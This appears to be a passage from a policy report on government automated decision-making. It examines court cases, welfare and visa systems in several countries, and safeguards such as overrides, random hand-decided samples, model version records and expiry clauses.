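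Houston's teachers challenged a program that estimated how much each of them had raised pupils' test scores. The school district could dismiss teachers whom the program rated poorly, but the software company kept the calculation secret even from the district. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge also noted that correcting one teacher's score could change everybody else's, which made the district reluctant to correct even a known error.

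The Houston judge reasoned that if a fair dismissal was impossible with a secret algorithm, the remedy was to stop using the algorithm for dismissals rather than to make the company reveal its method. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify, but the teachers never learned how the program worked.

People in the European Union can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could say it hadn't decided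 anything.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against her right to know.

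Both European cases concern private companies, but the GDPR also covers most public bodies. A welfare office that relies heavily on a purchased score could face the same argument. National law can still authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

### Why the outcomes differ

The software's formal role explains much of the difference. Loomis's judge could ignore the score, whereas Idaho's formula set the budget and Houston treated a low score as grounds for firing someone. American judges have also long considered many kinds of information at sentencing, while public benefits and some public jobs count legally as property that the state can't take away without a fair procedure.

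The Idaho plaintiffs had also obtained the formula, so they could show that it was bad. Loomis could not test the weights or prove that a lower score would have earned him a shorter sentence. The court's reasoning is weakest here, because the secrecy he complained about kept him from gathering the evidence he needed.

The SCHUFA test is better than the Loomis test because it depends on how much the decision-maker relies on the score. It could therefore narrow the loophole Green criticised, in which an official approves every result without reading it. But reliance is hard to prove, because a high rate of agreement with the software isn't enough evidence.

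### When software limits the reasons a court can read

A court usually reviews an official's decision by reading the official's reasons. Judges can't redo the work of an expert agency, so the law requires the agency to explain its decisions and keep a record. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that courts then often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. This kind of review works only if officials can write down their reasoning.

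The US Social Security Administration requires disability examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, for initial decisions. eCAT takes the examiner through a five-step test set by regulation. The examiner's answers become the official explanation of the decision, which judges may later read.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that such screens can exclude reasoning that the law allows. In an invented example, an examiner believes that a man with back pain could do his old job on most days, but not reliably enough to keep it. If the program offers only "can do past work" and "cannot do past work", the examiner might choose the first. A court would then read an explanation that omits the examiner's doubt, and the man's lawyer would not know there was anything to dispute.

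The agency has used the eCAT software to change how examiners apply the rules. One update stopped examiners from inadvertently using rule 204.00 to direct a decision, although the regulation itself did not change. The update may well have prevented mistakes, and it does not show that anyone lost benefits unfairly.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed a program that helps decide whether to detain people so that it could no longer recommend release. A study cited by Talbert estimated that this halved the number of releases. Officials may still have the legal power to release someone, but they are much less likely to use it when the program never recommends it.

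Talbert doesn't count how many disability claimants lost because of a missing option. Claimants who keep appealing can get a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who isn't bound by the examiner's explanation. The problem is therefore most serious for people who accept the first refusal because its reasons look complete.

### Canada's applicants guess at the rules

Canada's immigration department uses a program to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment of the program with Reddit posts by visa applicants. According to the assessment, the program can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one. The officers don't see the rules the program used to sort the case.

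The design is fairly careful on paper. The department kept a decision tree instead of a more complex model partly because a tree is easier to explain. It also tests the model for bias and logs officers' overrides, but publishes little of this material.

Little of this explanation reaches applicants. One man applied for a visa to change planes in Canada on his way to Japan, with a stopover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500 for the stay, but the department refused him because his finances were insufficient for the trip, apparently without telling him how much would be enough. A friend asked other Reddit users, "Is this not enough?" They couldn't know either, so people in such threads compare bank balances and advise one another to prove that they own property.

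Waiting is even harder to challenge, because if a program puts an application in a slower queue, the applicant has no refusal to appeal. Some users watched the official processing time rise from around 210 days to over 390. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and wondered whether to apply again or wait until the next year. A Canadian court can order the department to decide after an unreasonable delay, but that is a poor remedy for someone who needs help by November. The department's assessment nevertheless rated the program's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

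Only around 5 percent of the study's about 3,200 posts were directly about visitor visas, and people who post online are not typical applicants. Human officers wrote the refusals, so vague letters are not evidence that the program made mistakes. Applicants also couldn't tell whether the program had slowed down their own cases. That limits what the study can prove about the software, and it would limit an applicant's legal challenge in the same way.

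### South Africa's appeals repeated the same checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and about 8 million people now receive it. Every month a program checks applicants against bank records and government databases. Anyone with more than R624 of income that month doesn't qualify.

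Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes that appeals were also online-only, and the regulations did not allow appellants to submit new evidence. Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy school shoes for the sister's children. The bank check counts the deposit as income, and the program rejects her application. She can't submit a letter from her sister explaining the deposit, so her appeal fails for the same reason.

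The High Court in Pretoria struck down much of this system in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) ruled that people must be able to apply at the agency's offices and use new evidence on appeal. The judge limited the definition of income to regular money from work or investments, so not every deposit would count, and declared the bank and database checks invalid. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the judge called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating them.

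The judge went further and concluded that the government was using these barriers to save money. The Treasury replied that checks prevent fraud and that no other method could establish people's income as reliably. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the new regulations took effect. Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process, but the regulations also changed the income limit, so the digital process can't be the only cause.

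The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The campaigners who had brought the case cited a 33 percent rate of wrongful exclusion from the database checks and said that 99 percent of applicants' appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). That failure rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were right, because the appeals repeated the same checks.

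The government's main practical argument was that it could not stop using the automated system. About 15 million people are on it, and the government's lawyer told the court that replacing it with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*. One of the judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office instead.

The risk of paralysis is a strong objection to checking everybody by hand, but a much weaker one to human appeals. At ten minutes a person, monthly checks on 15 million people would take 30 million hours a year, the work of nearly 19,000 officials at 1,600 hours each. If 150,000 people a month disputed a rejection and each dispute took an hour, about 1,100 officials could handle them. The government still has reason to worry, because the High Court struck down the automated checks as well as the limits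 on appeals.

Both sides agreed in the High Court that 10 to 15 percent of approved applicants are not paid each month. The appeal court had not ruled by late November 2026, and allAfrica's *South Africa* reports that the government has delayed its plan for longer-term income support until the court rules.

### Australia's plan to automate judgement

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A 2026 bill to reform it proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum says these include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

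The last phrase probably has a legal purpose. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), the Federal Court held that a letter produced from a computer template was not a legal decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A definition that covers states of mind could prevent people from challenging automated NDIS decisions on that ground.

Delegating decisions to a program would also make other challenges harder. A person can ordinarily contest a discretionary decision by showing that the official ignored something important. A program uses whatever inputs its designers chose, so the person may have to challenge the design instead, which takes more expertise and access.

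In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked parliament to prohibit automated decision-making in the scheme. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, argued that the bill would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review and needed much better safeguards.

The government says the reforms as a whole are necessary to keep the scheme going for future generations. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) says its last amendments were meant to fight fraud and make the changes clearer. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026).

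The case for automation is easier to find in New Zealand, which expanded its use in welfare in May. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) argues that automation reduces delays and errors and gives case managers more time with clients. But New Zealand promises to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. It says it will leave the others to people, and those are the decisions the Australian definition covers.

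The dispute has continued since the vote. In September, Weisenberger objected that nobody had yet validated the algorithm the government plans to use to set disability funding (*I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, 2026). The same month, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

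From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make or help to make, according to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026). They don't have to disclose commercially confidential details. A disabled man could learn from a privacy policy that an agency uses a program, but not why the program gave him less support than last year.

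### Medicare's contractors earn more from refusals

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme in six states on 1 January 2026. Contractors use AI to help check whether certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, meet Medicare's rules before it pays for them.

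The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays the contractors a share of the spending they avert. A hypothetical contractor with a 10 percent share would earn $500 if it refused a $5,000 treatment and the treatment never happened, but nothing if it approved the treatment.

CMS has added some protections. A licensed clinician must make any decision against coverage, and the contractor's pay depends partly on the quality of its work. Medicare does have a problem with unnecessary treatment, and paying contractors for savings doesn't prove that they refuse too much. But a wrong refusal that nobody contests saves as much money as a correct one, so contractors have little financial reason to make challenges easy.

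A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, but the patient can't formally appeal the refusal. An appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and billed Medicare, and Medicare has denied the claim. A patient who can't risk having to pay $5,000 may never be able to appeal.

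## Which safeguards keep delegation reversible and open to audit?

An office can keep its software open to audit for a fraction of what the software saves. It can store every version, record why officials accept or reject the results, and have people decide a small random share of cases. Keeping enough trained staff that the office could stop using the software costs far more, and current laws hardly require it.

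The imaginary planning office from earlier decides 10,000 cases a year. Its tool cuts the time per case from 8 hours to about 3.4, so 21 officers can do the work of 50.

### Overriding the software, and giving reasons for accepting it

In Arkansas and in Australia's home care programme, the person who met the applicant could not correct a result that looked wrong. Letting that person override the result fixes this problem. If officials also record their reasons, an auditor can later check whether their overrides favoured some groups, as the overrides by Virginia's judges did.

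Polish caseworkers had to give a reason only when they changed the program's choice, so accepting it was always less work. An office could ask for a short reason whether officials accept the choice or change it. At five minutes a case, this would take 833 hours a year for 10,000 cases, or about half of one full-time job. Officials may soon start entering a stock phrase, so it might be better to spend the same time on fuller explanations in one case in ten, chosen at random after the official has decided.

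Evidence on whether human overrides work is mixed. Allegheny County's hotline staff caught only some of the wrong scores, and Green argues that ineffective oversight mainly reassures the public. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in London, calls for timely, meaningful and competent review. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that agencies must also keep assessing whether the oversight is effective, because otherwise it could make things worse for the people affected. One way to assess it is to plant errors in drafts and see whether reviewers catch them.

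### Storing versions, and noticing when they change

An auditor can rerun past decisions if the office keeps old versions of its model and their inputs, which costs little unless the office rents the model. Journalists' tests of Rotterdam's discontinued welfare model are good evidence that this approach works.

Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Caputo also proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which specifies when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. The agency would have to put any such update through a formal process. France's Constitutional Council similarly requires agencies to approve changes to an algorithm that decides alone.

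The hard part is deciding which updates are material enough to require review. An agency can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and count the results that differ. If review were required only when an update changed at least 1 percent of results, ten updates that each changed 0.9 percent could together change 9 percent without review. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one it formally approved, rather than with the one being replaced.

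### Deciding 200 cases by hand

The planning office randomly chooses 2 percent of its cases, or 200, for officers to decide without seeing the software's draft. The software processes the same cases separately so that the office can compare the results. At 8 hours each, the cases take officers 1,600 hours, which is one officer's working year.

Suppose the software is wrong in 20 of the 200 cases, or 10 percent. The margin of error is

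1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 percentage points. The error rate across all 10,000 cases is therefore probably between 6 and 14 percent. That is precise enough to refute a supplier who promised 98 percent accuracy, but not to detect a rise from 10 to 12 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and so four posts. The sample is also nearly useless for small groups. If a tenth of the applicants are disabled, it includes only about 20 of them, and the margin for that group is 13 points.

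A senior planner still has to judge the cases where the officer and the software disagree, since either may be wrong.

Random selection also provides cases that the software did not choose, like the random group that exposed the Swedish benefits model. A parole board can't release prisoners by lottery, but it could decide a random share of hearings without seeing the risk score. Louisiana's law rules out even that, since a moderate rating bars parole.

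One extra officer couldn't take over the whole caseload if a court stopped the tool, though. That officer would add only 200 cases a year to the 4,200 that the others could decide by hand. Reaching the staff of 35 considered earlier would take 14 extra posts. The office needs separate budgets for measuring error and for keeping the capacity to decide cases by hand.

### Practising without the software

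The office can use the sample to give all its officers some practice at no extra cost, by dividing the 200 cases among them so that each decides nine or ten a year by hand. That may be too few to maintain a difficult skill, but it is better than giving all the cases to one specialist who might leave.

The office could also switch the tool off for one week a year. It normally decides 200 cases a week. Without the tool, its staff would decide about 84, and clearing the other 116 afterwards would take about 390 hours, or a quarter of one full-time employee's working year.

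The evidence that planners would lose their skills by relying on software is thin, but the cyberattack on Hackney gives offices a more practical reason to rehearse working without it. A drill would show an office which records exist only inside the software, while staff can still retrieve them.

### Contracts and expiry dates

Contract terms can prevent some of the trouble Indiana had in leaving IBM. A public body can require its data in a format others can read, access to the code, a right to test it, and the supplier's help in leaving.

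The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires suppliers of proprietary software to deliver every released version to the federal department using it. The government keeps the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it. A department that rents a large language model over the internet would probably struggle to get such terms.

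The EU has tried to help buyers who adapt a product. Under its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must provide documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access. But the supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one.

Good contract terms may raise the price, and a government body still needs a replacement system before it can leave. The Post Office's contract for Horizon had an end date, but it kept extending the contract because no other system was ready.

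The same weakness affects expiry dates in legislation. An expiry date would counter the inertia that Pierson described, because the legislature would have to vote to keep a system. But an expiry date for TIGER alone would leave Louisiana's prisoners without the rating they need for parole. The clause that requires the rating has to expire at the same time, and the law should specify how the board decides afterwards. Even then, a busy legislature may renew both without scrutiny unless the agency has to publish the system's error rate before the vote.

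### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for public bodies, but many have not taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for the act's listed high-risk uses, which include deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards were late and compliance was more burdensome than expected.

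Once the EU AI Act's rules apply, public bodies must assign oversight of an AI system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, register their use of the system and tell people that it helped to decide their case. Before using it, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the act. Six months of logs may not be enough, since claimants in Michigan sued in 2015 over a program that had been used to accuse people since October 2013.

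The act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, which is analysed in a study by the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). Most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But this right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so people may have to wait until then to exercise the right.

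Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an agency to suspend a system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is the closest the EU comes to a rule on returning decisions to people, but it doesn't require the agency to have staff who could take over. An agency without such staff could comply only by leaving cases undecided.

Britain used to prohibit significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) now allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

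These safeguards apply only when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may define that phrase by regulation, with parliament's approval. If they define it broadly, decisions that an official approves in a minute could lose the safeguards. The data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that the level of human oversight varies widely and that 91 percent of British adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input.

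Canada's directive covers any "system, tool, or statistical model" used for an administrative decision, so it would apply to a plain formula like Robodebt's, which a law limited to AI might miss. Its 2023 text, which the government has since revised, requires explanations and information about how to challenge a decision. For systems with a higher impact, a human must make the final decision, and the department needs a continuity plan in case the system becomes unavailable. None of the other rules comes closer to planning for a return to working without the system, but a department could meet this requirement with a backup server. The department that wants the system completes the assessment that determines the system's impact level.

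Australia has no general law on automated decisions yet, although the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a framework in July 2023. *Use of automated decision making by government*, from the Attorney-General's Department, found 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions, only some of which had safeguards. iTnews reports that in 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to lead work on a common framework. The information commissioner had found that only 4 of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed that they did so.

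According to the OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission federal bills, Australian Senate committees already check whether new powers would use automation to apply fixed criteria to decisions that should depend on the individual case. This check depends on what the department discloses, as the home care rules showed. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions across government.

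| | Help with contesting a decision | Help with returning to human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice and a right to an explanation | Duty to suspend a risky system |
| UK | Information, comment, human intervention and challenge | None |
| Canada | Explanation and recourse | Continuity plans for higher-impact systems |
| Australia | Varies between statutes | No general rule yet |
| New Zealand | Notice, and existing routes of appeal | No expiry date on the general power |

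### New Zealand widens the power to automate

New Zealand's parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that speeds up legislation. The governor-general approved it on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make "any decision" under specified provisions. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry said it would not use generative AI such as ChatGPT.

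The New Zealand Government wants support to reach people efficiently, consistently and sustainably. In *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a statement published with the bill, the Ministry of Social Development also says that automation will free frontline staff for work such as talking to people about jobs. The ministry expects the wider package, which includes an earlier law, to save NZ$158 million over five years.

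Under New Zealand's yearly reviews, the program can renew a benefit when the person confirms that nothing has changed, and suspend it when the person doesn't reply in time. Michigan's program also acted when people didn't reply, but it accused them of fraud. The ministry must normally give 20 working days' notice, and people can reply by phone or post as well as online. Staff check some cases themselves, such as those of people who have reported no change for three years. If the ministry can't remove an unintended bias from a process, its own standard requires substantial human involvement.

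The privacy commissioner supported the stronger safeguards but was still concerned that the power was so general. The Green Party (2026) argued that a computer can't weigh what a refusal would do to a family, and cited Robodebt. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, parliament held no committee hearings and took no public submissions.

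The bill's general power to automate has no expiry date, although its power to make transitional regulations ends after three years. The plan may still be easier to reverse than one that cuts staff. The ministry attributes the bill's own savings, about NZ$20.5 million, to a change in payments when a child turns 18, rather than to staff cuts. If the case managers stay and move to employment advice, the ministry could call them back to assess claims, at least while they remember how.

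### The case against heavy safeguards

Safeguards can make government slower without making it more accountable. Caputo calls their accumulated burden a "scrutability tax." In Caputo's example, changing one number in an American air quality standard took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction. If a benefits office needed a similar process for every software update, it might keep using a version it knew was faulty.

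Caputo proposes "deference to audit", in which courts would give weight to an agency's decisions if it had tested its AI to a set standard. An agency can reuse one audit across many cases. If an audit takes 2,000 hours, that is 12 minutes per decision over 10,000 decisions, but only about 7 seconds over a million. This favours large agencies, and small councils would probably have to share audits. A court would also need to check that the audit covered the kind of case in front of it.

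Human decisions bring back human inconsistency. An override lets an official correct a program that ignores a woman's dementia, but it also lets him be generous to applicants who remind him of his mother. In the hand-decided sample, two neighbours with identical lofts could get different answers because one had a strict officer. The old Dutch student grants office is a good reason not to assume that the human answer is right. Such inconsistency is a good reason to record overrides and compare officers, but a weaker reason to forbid overrides, since software can repeat one mistake in every similar case.

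Staffing is a weak objection to the measuring safeguards. In the planning office, written reasons, the hand-decided sample and the week without the tool together use fewer than 2 of the 29 posts that the tool saved. The reserve of 14 officers uses almost half of those posts, so the objection is strong there.

The office may not need the full reserve if it decides in advance which cases it would handle first. Its 21 officers could keep up with the urgent cases by hand if those made up less than 42 percent of the total. Most loft conversions can wait, but an office that assesses home care can safely postpone far fewer cases and would have to keep more of its staff.
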